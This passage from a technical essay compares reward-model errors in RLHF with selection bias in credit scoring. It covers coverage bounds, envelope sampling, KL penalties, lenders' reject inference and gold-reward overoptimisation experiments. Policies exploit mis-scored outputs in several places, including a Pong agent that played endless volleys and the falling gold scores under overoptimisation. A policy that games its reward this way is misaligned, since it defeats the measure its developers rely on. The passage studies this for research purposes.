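Let $j$ be the reward model before correction, $r$ the corrected version, and $h$ the true reward. Let $J$ be the training objective computed with $h$. The regret is $J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r)$, the amount lost by training on $r$ when one would have liked to train on $h$. If the developer draws the outputs for labelling from a distribution $\rho$, then

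$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C \;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r), \qquad C = \sup_{0\le t\le 1}\,\max_y \frac{\pi_{r_t}(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

with $r_t = (1-t)r + th$. The variance is the labelling error, meaning the error that remains in the corrected reward model on outputs like those people labelled. The coverage factor $C$ compares how often training could lead the policy to produce an output with how often $\rho$ produces it, and takes the worst case. In the proof, Dandapanthula and colleagues move the reward gradually from $r$ to $h$. The loss at each step depends on the variance of the error under the policy at that point, and $C$ converts this into a variance under $\rho$.

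In the worked example, with no corrections and $\rho = \pi$, the variance is 0.12, but the coverage factor is 21. The resulting bound of 4.9 is loose, since the actual regret is 1.0. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also combines the reward model's error on its training data with a coverage coefficient, but its coefficient averages the probability ratios instead of taking the largest. In the example, that coefficient is 3.6. Multiplying it by the root-mean-square error of 0.35 gives 1.26, almost exactly how much the reward model overrates the trained policy's outputs on average.

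The developer does not know $h$, so cannot calculate $C$. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that $h$ and $r$ both belong to a set $\mathcal{F}$ of rewards near $j$, and look for the $\rho$ that does best in the worst case. Their answer is the envelope distribution:

$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{\bar\pi(y)}{\sum_{y'} \bar\pi(y')}, \qquad \bar\pi(y) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \pi_f(y)$$

The distribution $\rho^*$ gives each output $y$ the highest probability $\bar\pi(y)$ that training could give it under any reward in $\mathcal{F}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The worst-case coverage factor of any $\rho$ is the largest value of $\bar\pi(y)/\rho(y)$. This can't be smaller than the ratio's average under $\rho$, which is $\sum \bar\pi$ for every $\rho$ that covers all the outputs. The ratio is constant for $\rho^*$, so its largest value equals that average, which makes $\rho^*$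 optimal.

In the set $\mathcal{F}$, the correction to $j$ has a standard deviation of at most $M$ over the outputs of $\pi_j$, the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, and its values on any two outputs differ by at most $S$. The envelope then depends only on $\pi_j(y)$. A developer can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from $\pi_j$ and keeping rarer ones with higher probability.

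For the worked example with 256 labels, these formulas give the following results when $M$ and $S$ are just large enough to include the truth.

| Source of the labelled outputs | Bad outputs corrected, of 100 | Bad share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7 | 61% |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected reward model | 80 | 25% |
| Envelope | 92 | 12% |

Experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues on clinical notes and on flattery also favour the envelope over the starting policy.

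Most of the gain in the table comes from looking at what the policy would produce after training, which can be done without an envelope. The envelope matters more when the errors differ in size. Suppose two bad outputs are equally common before training, but the reward model overrates one by two points more than the other. Training at $\beta = 4$ makes the more overrated output about 3,000 times as common as the other. Samples from the trained policy would then almost all show the worst error, so we would learn little from them about the next one.

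However, the envelope also favours rare outputs that are harmless. The table treats all good outputs as a single output. If 10,000 equally likely good outputs shared the 97%, only 9% of envelope samples would be bad, compared with 63% of samples from the trained policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that extra harmless outputs raise the number of labels the envelope requires. This seriously qualifies the $K \log K$ result for language, where harmless variations are almost unlimited.

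### When the policy stops producing a bad output

Suppose that the developer has corrected all 100 bad outputs. They now score −1, and training reduces their share to

$$\frac{0.03\,e^{-4}}{0.97 + 0.03\,e^{-4}} \approx 0.06\%$$

This is what the developer wanted, but a fresh batch of 256 samples will now contain 0.145 bad outputs on average, and about 86% of such batches will contain none. A new reward model fitted only to that batch has almost no evidence for the penalty, so its score for bad outputs could be almost anything.

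The damage depends on which policy the next round of training starts from. If the score returns to +1 and the developer retrains from the original policy, the bad share goes back to 63%. If the developer continues from the improved policy, the share rises only to 3%, because the new tilt exactly cancels the old one. A second round with the same mistake would then raise it to 63%. These figures assume the least favourable generalisation and extend the arithmetic of Dandapanthula and colleagues to a case they do not discuss.

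The developer can largely avoid the problem by keeping the old ratings in the training data. These ratings remain valid because a summary that was marked down last year for omitting an allergy is still flawed. Old ratings are less useful if the reward model's low score was never based on good evidence.

### Underrated outputs and refused loans

Now suppose the signs in the example are reversed, so that 3% of summaries point out a contradiction in the doctor's notes and are worth +1, but the reward model scores them −1. Training would raise their share to 63% if the score were right, but with the wrong score their share falls to about 0.06%, as it did for the correctly penalized outputs.

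A lender deciding whether to keep lending to a group of people has a similar problem, which Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, solved for applicants who all look alike. Each repays with the same unknown probability $p$. A loan earns the lender $1-c$ if the borrower repays and loses $c$ if not, so lending is profitable when $p$ is above $c$. A refusal earns zero and reveals nothing. The lender's belief consists of the number of outcomes $n$ behind it and the estimated repayment rate $\hat p$. If $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later applicant, the value of the best strategy satisfies

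$$V(n,\hat p) = \max\Big\{0,\;\; \hat p - c + \gamma\big[\hat p\,V(n{+}1,\hat p^{+}) + (1-\hat p)\,V(n{+}1,\hat p^{-})\big]\Big\}$$

$\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ are the updated estimates after a repayment and a default, and the zero is the value of refusing. A refusal leaves $n$ and $\hat p$ unchanged, so if refusing is best once, it is best for every later applicant too.

Take $c = 0.6$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a lender who begins with one imagined repayment and one imagined default, so that $\hat p = 1/2$. The first loan has an expected loss of 0.1. If the borrower repays, the estimate rises to 2/3, and lending to everyone from then on is worth 0.67. After discounting and multiplying by the 1/2 chance of repayment, that adds 0.3, which exceeds the expected loss, so the lender should make the loan. If the first borrower defaults, the estimate falls to 1/3. The next loan would have an expected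 loss of 0.27, more than any information from it could be worth, so the lender stops for good.

Suppose the true repayment rate is 70%, which makes the group profitable. There is still a 30% chance that the first borrower defaults, after which the lender never lends to the group again. The lender's reasoning is sound, because experiments cost money and, with discounting, it is sometimes best to give up and risk being wrong.

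Wei also proves that the best strategy is most lenient at first, when the lender learns most from each outcome, and gradually tightens towards the cutoff $c$. Without discounting, a lender who maximises the long-run average should give every applicant some chance of acceptance, whatever the lender currently believes, because any finite cost of learning eventually becomes negligible. The result does not establish how large that chance should be.

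Ordinary reward-model training gives no weight to information. The tilt lowers an output's probability based on its score, whether 10,000 ratings support that score or none do.

### Why overrating and underrating differ

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes mistaken loan refusals as self-fulfilling and mistaken approvals as self-correcting, because only an approved loan has an outcome that can reveal the mistake.

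The asymmetry remains even if the learner never stops sampling. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The learner draws ten more if the first two average above zero, and only one more otherwise. The overall average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten later ones bring the expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, the single later payoff brings it up only to −2/3. The bias fades as samples accumulate. A learner who uses Bayes' rule has no bias on average across many problems, but in Denrell's normal-distribution case such learners still underestimate more often than they overestimate.

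For reward models, all this assumes that people keep rating outputs as the policy changes. If the developer collects every label before training, rare overrated outputs can also go unnoticed, as the first half of the worked example showed. Dandapanthula and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, where the reward model underrates what the starting policy usually writes. The error then shows up immediately in labels from the starting policy, but the policy trained on that reward model produces those outputs less often.

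In both versions of the example, 256 samples from the starting policy contain an average of about eight mis-scored outputs. 256 samples from the trained policy contain an average of about 161 such outputs if the reward model overrates them and 0.145 if it underrates them. A developer worried about both kinds of error therefore has a reason to label outputs from both policies.

### What exploration buys and costs

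Exploration means choosing some cases for what they might reveal, not just for their expected value. Pacchiano and colleagues do this by temporarily adding each new applicant to the training data as if the loan had been repaid, retraining the model, and approving the applicant if it now predicts repayment. If many similar people have already defaulted, one invented repayment changes little and the applicant is still refused. If there is little evidence, it can change the decision. Among applicants whom the ordinary model refused, the method was three to five times as likely to approve those who deserved a loan as those who did not.

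This approach leads to more bad loans, particularly early on, according to *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023), which notes that later work reduced the problem by adding the invented label only with a small probability. A developer usually loses less by exploring than a lender does, but treating unrated outputs as good is dangerous if no new ratings follow. The developer would then add deliberate overrating to any errors the reward model already had, and training would amplify it.

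Random sampling from the policy provides some exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method that, in each round, compares an output from the current policy with one from the starting policy, then refits the model and retrains the policy. Total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, provided the model can represent the true preferences. But the bound contains a factor of $e^{\beta}$, which is about 55 at $\beta = 4$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 10$.

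*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies online DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons between pairs of outputs from the current policy, without a separate reward model. Even with only two possible outputs, online DPO has a substantial chance, from some starting policies, of missing the better one for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\beta/8}$ rounds. At $\beta = 100$, a very weak KL penalty, that is about 134,000 rounds. The paper's remedy adds a term to the training loss that pushes the policy away from what the starting policy already writes.

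These two results are compatible. In both, the difficulty can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, and Wu and colleagues also keep drawing half of their outputs from a policy that training has not changed.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A stronger penalty (a smaller $\beta$) limits both kinds of error. The table shows the effect of the tilt on outputs that start with a 3% share.

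| $\beta$ | Share after training if scored +1 | Share after training if scored −1 | Number expected in 256 samples if scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.1% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.06% | 0.145 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.003 |

At $\beta = 1$ the overrated outputs stay fairly rare and the penalised ones still appear in most batches. But an output that deserved its +1 would also reach only 8%, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a score is right and so limits improvements and errors equally.

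It does guarantee that no output's probability falls to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, each output's final probability is between $e^{-\beta}$ and $e^{\beta}$ times its starting probability. At $\beta = 4$, an underrated output can become at most 55 times rarer.

This guarantee depends on the range of the scores, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can go wrong when that range has no limit. The paper treats a score as the true value plus an error, and assumes that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare. For instance, let the chance of an error above $t$ be $1/t^2$. A policy that produces outputs with errors above 1,000 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average score, even if the true value does not improve, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead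 produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00015.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty keeps improving the true value if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. They found that the score distributions of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Limiting the range of scores rules out the extreme case but not the ordinary one, since every score in the worked example lies between −1 and +1.

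### How far the assumptions hold

All the shares above assume that training reaches the exact tilt. Real training takes many small steps, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the path it takes can affect the result. In the paper's constructed example, the starting policy produces the best output with probability at least one in six. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of outputs in proportion to their reward, then drives the best output's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery can take exponentially many steps. This happens even with a perfectly accurate reward, no sampling noise, and a KL penalty of any strength. The example is artificial, but Huang and colleagues expect the effect to occur in practice. If it does, good outputs can stop appearing among those rated even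 when nobody has underrated them.

Their solution is to reset the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at regular intervals. They assume the reward is correct. When it is wrong, resetting compounds the error, because two full rounds at $\beta = 4$ with the same reward model have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 8$. In the worked example, the bad share would rise from 63% to 99%.

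The claim that the envelope gives the best worst-case coverage also depends on the true reward lying near the current reward model. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that this usually cannot be verified. The regret bound holds without this assumption.

In practice, they set $M$ to roughly the typical disagreement between the true reward and the reward model on outputs from $\pi_j$. Estimating that disagreement requires labels, and the estimate provides little information about outputs that $\pi_j$ rarely produces. They choose $S$ so that a target share of samples passes the filter, 80% in their main experiment on clinical notes. The choice of $S$ therefore depends on how much sampling the filter requires and isn't directly tied to how wrong the reward model might be.

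A poor choice of $S$ may do little harm for overrated outputs. If $S = 0.5$ in the worked example, a quarter of the value actually needed, 85% of envelope samples would still be bad outputs, because $\pi_j$ already produces so many of them.

Underrated outputs are harder to recover. Suppose a summary is as good as the ordinary ones but scores five points lower. At $\beta = 4$, training makes it $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times rarer relative to them. With $S = 2$, the envelope can restore a factor of at most $e^{8}$, about 3,000, which leaves the summary at least 160,000 times rarer than in samples from the starting policy.

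## Lenders that approved applicants they would normally refuse

A lender can test reject inference by approving some people it would normally refuse and waiting to see who repays. It can then fit one scorecard to the applicants it would have accepted anyway, fit another with a correction for the rejects, and compare the two on everyone it approved. Kozodoi and colleagues (2019) call this comparison the acid test of a correction. Few lenders run it because of the cost. Of the 1,967 loans that Monedo approved at random, about 1,300 went bad.

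Public loan records can't replace such a test. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, which cover 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, so if LendingClub had approved every applicant, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%. The features of the two groups are also not quite comparable, because the records list the amount requested for rejected applications, while LendingClub may have reduced the amount listed for loans.

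Many researchers therefore test corrections on accepted applicants whom they left out of the training data. They often measure how well a scorecard ranks people by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of defaulters that a scorecard catches against the share of repayers that it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer:

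$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{bad}}) > s(X_{\text{good}})\big)$$

A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

On Monedo's data, tests on accepted applicants were misleading. Kozodoi and colleagues found that counting every reject as a default raised the AUC on held-out accepts from .730 to .733, but lowered it from .801 to .680 on the randomly approved applicants. They also ranked 28 variants of one correction method on both groups, and the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. A lender that picked the variant with the best result on accepts would therefore have done about as well choosing one at random. The variants may have performed much alike, which would weaken any correlation.

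### A credit provider that accepted almost everyone

Banasik and Crook had records of 12,208 applicants to a British credit provider. The provider occasionally accepted nearly everyone to collect data that needed no reject inference, and it recorded which applicants it would normally have refused. An applicant counted as bad if the provider sent the account for debt recovery within 12 months.

At its real threshold, the provider would normally have accepted about two-thirds of these applicants. A model built on only those people predicted the behaviour of all applicants as well as a model built on everyone, so there was nothing to correct. Banasik and Crook suggest that this was because nearly 30% of the normally accepted applicants were bad, which gave the model plenty of bad cases to learn from.

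To study a stricter lender, they had to simulate one. They fitted a scorecard to the 2,540 Scottish applicants, to stand in for the lender's old one, and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants. They split the ranked applicants into five bands of nearly equal size. In the best band 89.2% repaid, and in the worst 44.9%. They then supposed that the lender had accepted only the best band, or the best two, and so on. For each case they built a model on two-thirds of the accepted group and tested it on the remaining third, and also on a third of all applicants.

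| Model built on | Share of that group who repaid | Correct on the same group | Correct on all applicants | Correct on all applicants, overall repayment rate known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best band | 89.2% | 89.3% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Best two bands | 84.9% | 83.4% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| Best three bands | 78.4% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Best four bands | 72.0% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| All five bands | 66.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |

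The model built on the best band is right 89.3% of the time when tested on similar people, which is hardly better than predicting that everyone in that band will repay. On all applicants it is right 70.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% for predicting that everyone will repay. A model built on all applicants is right 73.7% of the time, so perfect information about the rejects would add 3.48 percentage points of accuracy. Part of that gap may come from sample size, since the best-band model had 1,289 training cases and the full model had 6,446.

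Most of the gap comes from the cutoff. Banasik and Crook set each cutoff so that the number of predicted repayers matched the actual number in the model's own training data. This made the best-band model's cutoff too lenient for a population in which a third of applicants were bad. When they changed only that cutoff, so that the model predicted the right number of repayers among all applicants, accuracy rose to 72.6%. That recovers 2.36 of the 3.48 points without information about which rejects would default. A lender would need only 400 randomly approved loans to estimate the overall repayment rate, usually to within 5 percentage points.

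### Why reweighting made the ranking worse

The corrections did much less than the change of cutoff. For the best band, reweighting lowered the AUC on all applicants (the share of defaulter-repayer pairs ranked in the right order) from .782 to .736, while the model built on everyone reached .805. The drop was larger with the best two bands, from .793 to .708, and almost disappeared with the best four.

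The problem is visible in the training data for the best band, which contained 1,289 accepted applicants and 5,157 rejected ones. Based on the estimated approval probabilities used to set the weights, 1,122 of the accepted applicants resembled typical accepts and the other 167 resembled rejects. After weighting, those 167 had to represent all 5,157 rejects, or about 31 each. The 37 of them with the lowest estimated chance of approval represented 4,641 applicants, or about 125 each.

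These 167 people represented the rejects poorly. Only 17 of them (10%) were bad, slightly below the rate for the other accepts. Their weights imply that about 16% of the rejects would have been bad, but the true figure was 39%. Reweighting therefore put most of the weight on a small group whose applications resembled those of rejects but who repaid about as often as the other accepts.

Banasik and Crook conclude that reweighting should help when a lender has accepted many people who resemble rejected applicants and who then repay distinctly badly. A lender that refuses most applicants has the most to gain from a correction but is unlikely to have many such borrowers.

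The bivariate probit model changed the best-band AUC from .7842 to .7844. The error correlation it relies on was −0.03, with no sign that it differed from zero. Combining this model with reweighting classified fewer applicants correctly than either method alone. The best-band version of the combination was right for 56.8% of all applicants, below the 66.6% from predicting that everyone would repay.

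These results come from one data set and an invented approval process, so they don't show that the methods always fail. Ogundimu (2024), in *On Lasso and adaptive Lasso for non-random sample in credit scoring*, says it is still unsettled whether sample selection models are useful.

### A ceiling on the gain from perfect labels

In *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability*, Verstraeten and Van den Poel asked how much a lender would gain if it could correctly label every applicant it rejected. They used records from a Belgian mail-order company where staff reviewed many orders by hand, regardless of the automatic score. Staff approved 2,009 orders that had failed the automatic scoring, and 5.3% of those customers defaulted, compared with 1.7% for orders that had passed.

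A model built only on orders that had passed ranked the failed ones much less well, with an AUC 8.12 percentage points lower. Replacing some of its training cases with failed orders, in proportion to their share of all orders, raised the AUC on a mixed test set only from .749 to .755, with 7,622 training cases either way. The largest gain in profit was about 1%, or about 3% when Verstraeten and Van den Poel simulated a stricter company that accepted 70% of orders. Adding more of the plentiful orders that had passed eventually removed the disadvantage in predictive accuracy, but not in profit.

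They treat the 1% as an upper limit on what reject inference could earn this company. That limit may be too low, because staff had refused another 3,228 orders that failed the score, and those customers were presumably worse risks than the ones staff approved. But the comparison holds sample size fixed, so it supports the view that knowing individual rejects' outcomes improves a scorecard only modestly when the lender accepts most applicants.

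### Labelling only some of the rejects

The work on Monedo's loans tests newer methods on a stricter lender with far more data about each applicant. Kozodoi and colleagues had 2,409 features for each of 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and the random sample. Their training method, bias-aware self-learning, extends the old practice of using a scorecard to label rejects. It doesn't try to label all of them. The steps are:

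1. Train an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how unusual a case is, on the accepts. Use it to score each reject's similarity to them, and drop the rejects that are most different, because predictions about them are unreliable, and the most similar, because they add little.
2. Draw a random sample of the remaining rejects. Fit a logistic regression to the labelled cases and use it to predict each sampled reject's risk.
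3. Label only the extremes. Rejects with the lowest predicted risk count as good and those with the highest count as bad. The method takes more from the risky end, since rejects as a group should be worse than accepts.
4. Add these cases to the training data and fit the actual scorecard, which uses boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of model.
5. Estimate the new scorecard's performance on a mix of accepts and rejects. Return to step 2 if it has improved, and otherwise stop and keep the best scorecard so far.

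Step 2 uses logistic regression, the simpler model, because it gives less extreme probabilities than boosted trees and can extend a trend beyond the range of the accepted applicants. A decision tree predicts the same value everywhere past the last split it learned. Using different models for labelling and scoring also makes it less likely that a model will reinforce its own mistakes.

Kozodoi and colleagues first tried the method on simulated applicants. A simulated lender received 500 batches of applications. In each batch it accepted the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, observed their outcomes and refitted its scorecard. The researchers measured performance by the bad rate among the applicants a scorecard would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%. Training only on accepted applicants raised that rate by about 6 percentage points compared with training on everyone,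 and self-learning removed about a quarter of the increase. Self-learning helped when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants, in a population where 30% were good.

On Monedo's real loans, with the randomly approved applicants as the test, the results were as follows.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | .798 | 23.9% |
| Label every reject as bad | .668 | 31.4% |
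| Bivariate probit | .744 | 30.2% |
| Labels based on credit-bureau scores | .798 | 25.1% |
| Label rejects by a risk threshold | .803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | .804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model with boosted trees | .803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | .804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .817 | 22.1% |

Compared with ignoring the rejects, self-learning avoids about two bad loans per 100. None of the older methods avoids even one, and several result in more bad loans. Reweighting did slightly better here than in Banasik and Crook's experiment, perhaps because 39% of Monedo's accepted borrowers were bad, which gave it more bad cases to weight.

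Most of self-learning's advantage comes from labelling only some of the rejects. An ordinary version, without the filter and the other changes, gave a bad rate of 23.9%, the same as ignoring rejects. Adding the filter improved the method's overall ranking more than any other single change. In the simulations, the best scorecards used labels for only about 3% to 9% of the rejects. Labelling all of them made the training data look like the applicant population, but the errors in the guessed labels outweighed the benefit.

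The crudest method, which labelled every reject as bad, ruined the scorecard even though its labels were probably right for most rejects. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, and 39% of those were bad, then an overall bad rate of 66% means that about 78% of rejects would have been bad. The method most likely failed because the model learned to predict Monedo's old decisions instead of repayment.

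### When Heckman models do better

Banasik and Crook had used a bivariate probit model on a lender whose approvals were mostly predictable from the recorded features. Kozodoi and colleagues varied how predictable approvals were in their simulation. They gave each applicant three features but let the scorecard use only two, then overrode a growing share of its decisions based on the third. This gradually moved the labels from missing at random (MAR) to missing not at random (MNAR).

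With few overrides, the Heckman model performed much worse than a scorecard that ignored the rejects. It outperformed self-learning only when overrides affected more than about 20% of applications. When an accurate scorecard makes nearly every decision, approval and repayment are so closely linked that the model can't separate their effects, but overrides weaken that link.

Monedo's approval process was fully automated, which fits the poor result for bivariate probit in the table. A bank whose loan officers often overrule the scorecard might get a different result.

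### Correcting the evaluation

In the simulation, ignoring rejected applicants harmed the lender's estimate of a scorecard's performance far more than the scorecard itself. The estimated share of bad borrowers among the people the scorecard approved was 1.4% when it was tested on accepted applicants, but 21% when it was tested on a sample of all applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues correct this with a procedure they call Bayesian evaluation. The lender combines accepted and rejected applications in one test set. Accepted applications keep their observed outcomes. For each rejected application, the lender uses its existing scorecard to estimate the probability of default, then randomly marks the application as a default with that probability. It measures the new scorecard's performance on the full test set, then redraws the outcomes of all the rejected applications and measures again until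 the average performance settles.

Suppose a new scorecard would approve 100 people in the test set. The lender had previously accepted 60 of them, of whom 3 defaulted, and rejected the other 40, whose average estimated risk is 30%. A test on the accepted applicants alone gives a bad rate of 5%. Bayesian evaluation adds an average of 12 defaults from the rejected applicants, which gives 15%. The lender could calculate a simple bad rate like this directly, but measures such as AUC depend on the combination of all the outcomes, and repeated draws of the rejected applicants' outcomes can estimate those too.

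The table gives the typical error in predicting how a scorecard would perform on Monedo's randomly approved applicants.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate among approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only | .123 | .036 |
| Accepts, reweighted | .128 | .032 |
| Bayesian evaluation | .011 | .013 |

Testing a scorecard only on accepted applicants can overstate or understate how well it ranks all applicants. In Banasik and Crook's data, the best-band model had an AUC of .865 on its own band and .782 on all applicants. In the 2019 experiments on Monedo's loans, the scorecard that ignored rejects had an AUC of .730 on accepted applicants and .801 on the random sample. Accepted applicants can be harder to rank because the most obvious bad risks are missing, so a lender can't correct its test results by always subtracting a margin.

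Guesses from the old scorecard help here, even though they do little for training. A lender that tests a scorecard on accepts alone has to assume it will perform as well on rejects, which is badly wrong. The guesses at least reflect the higher risk of rejects, and an approximate level of risk is enough to remove much of the error. In the simulation, the method beat a test on accepts even when Kozodoi and colleagues severely corrupted the guesses. It still left a typical error of 9 percentage points in the bad rate, down from 20.

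The method misses any mistakes the new scorecard shares with the old one, because the invented outcomes will agree with those mistakes. It also needs a test set with the right mix of accepts and rejects, which Monedo's file probably doesn't have. Accepts make up 69% of the accepted and rejected applications in the file, and 39% of the accepts were bad. Even if every reject had been bad, the overall bad rate would be 58%, below the 66% in the random sample. Either the file leaves out many rejects, which the historical approval rate of 20% to 40% suggests, or the random sample came from a riskier period.

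In the 2025 version of their paper, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that self-learning could raise the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and Bayesian evaluation by up to 5.76. They consider correcting the evaluation much more promising. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the gain from self-learning comes from approving better applicants at a given approval rate, while the gain from Bayesian evaluation comes from choosing a better approval rate. Both also depend on assumed loan sizes, interest rates and losses. The size of the measured errors is stronger evidence because it comes directly from the randomly approved loans.

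### Evidence from credit bureaus

A lender that won't make trial loans can look at how the applicants it rejected handled other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgage applicants. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia tested this industry practice on a nationally representative sample of American credit-bureau records in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (2013).

Barakova and colleagues found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly harmed the accuracy of default forecasts but had little effect on how well the scores separated good risks from bad. This agrees with Banasik and Crook, whose best-band model lost only .023 in AUC but needed a new cutoff. In both studies, a scorecard built on accepted applicants ranked applicants reasonably well, and its main error was in estimating the group's overall risk. Barakova and colleagues also found that checking a scorecard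 only on accepted applicants can be misleading.

The kind of bureau data used to label rejected applicants matters. In the tests on Monedo's loans, labelling them by their bureau scores gave a higher bad rate than leaving them out. A bureau score is another prediction, whereas a missed payment to another lender is an observed outcome. Records of missed payments are imperfect too, but their errors need not match those of the lender's own scorecard.

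### What carries over to reward models

The lending finding that applies best to reward models is that correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out on-policy comparisons is like a lender who tests a scorecard on the applicants it accepted. In both cases, a good result is weak evidence of accuracy on the cases left out, which are the outputs the policy didn't produce and the applicants the lender refused.

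Better evaluation would also help. Bayesian evaluation made money for the simulated lender by improving its choice of approval rate, without changing the scorecard. A developer similarly chooses how hard to train against the reward model. In the worked example, rating the trained policy's outputs would show that the reward model's accuracy had fallen from 97% to 37%. The developer could then train less or repair the reward model first.

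However, developers shouldn't copy the practice of drawing invented labels. Those labels would most naturally come from the existing reward model, so they would repeat its mistakes. A lender's guesses are useful because it has good reason to think rejected applicants are riskier on average. Developers have no similar reason to think the outputs a policy avoids are worse, because those outputs may have been rightly penalised or wrongly underrated.

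In Banasik and Crook's data, most of the improvement came from changing the cutoff. This has no counterpart in ordinary policy training, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the trained policy unchanged. Knowing the overall approval rate of a policy's outputs would help a developer who applies a threshold to the score, for example to block poor answers, but it would not change which answers training makes more common.

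With an AUC of .782 instead of .805, a lender ranks about two more pairs of borrowers in every hundred in the wrong order. Training a policy against a reward model can amplify such mistakes, so a small loss of ranking accuracy in a test can still lead to many bad outputs.

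## Simulations of repeated reward-model training

AI researchers can test what a reward model gets wrong by using a larger reward model, called a gold reward model, in place of people. The gold model can score any output, including outputs the policy has stopped producing, so researchers can retrain a policy and a smaller reward model in turn and check both against the gold scores after every round. This is much cheaper than the similar test for a lender, which has to make bad loans to find out what its scorecard gets wrong.

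### History: 2017 to 2022

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), used policies that played Atari games or moved simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and fitted a reward model to which clip people preferred. The policy trained against the reward model at the same time and kept supplying new clips.

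To test whether collecting new clips during training mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected all its labels at the start. A program with access to the true reward supplied 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. This version did poorly, even though it had as many labels as the full method. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's behaviour had moved away from the early clips, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed few points being won.

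Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a chatbot's reward model. In each round, they collected new comparisons of outputs from their best policies, added them to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They collected outputs from several snapshots of the policy at once because RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied.

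The final reward model gave higher scores to outputs sampled from newer policies. That measurement is partly circular, since the policies had been trained to score well on similar reward models. A comparison judged by crowdworkers is more convincing. They preferred a policy trained with a reward model fitted to a mixture of original and newer data over one whose reward model was fitted to an equal amount of original data, so newer samples helped even without a larger dataset.

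Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the gold reward model because human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 3 million to 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

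The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. (Earlier formulas used $\beta$ for the strength of training, which is unrelated.) Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy and had much the same effect as stopping early.

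More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data made no difference, but four times as much data helped substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of data size.

They did not run repeated rounds, but they used their formula to predict the result. If the developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model for each, the gold score should rise by

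$$\beta\, d \log k$$

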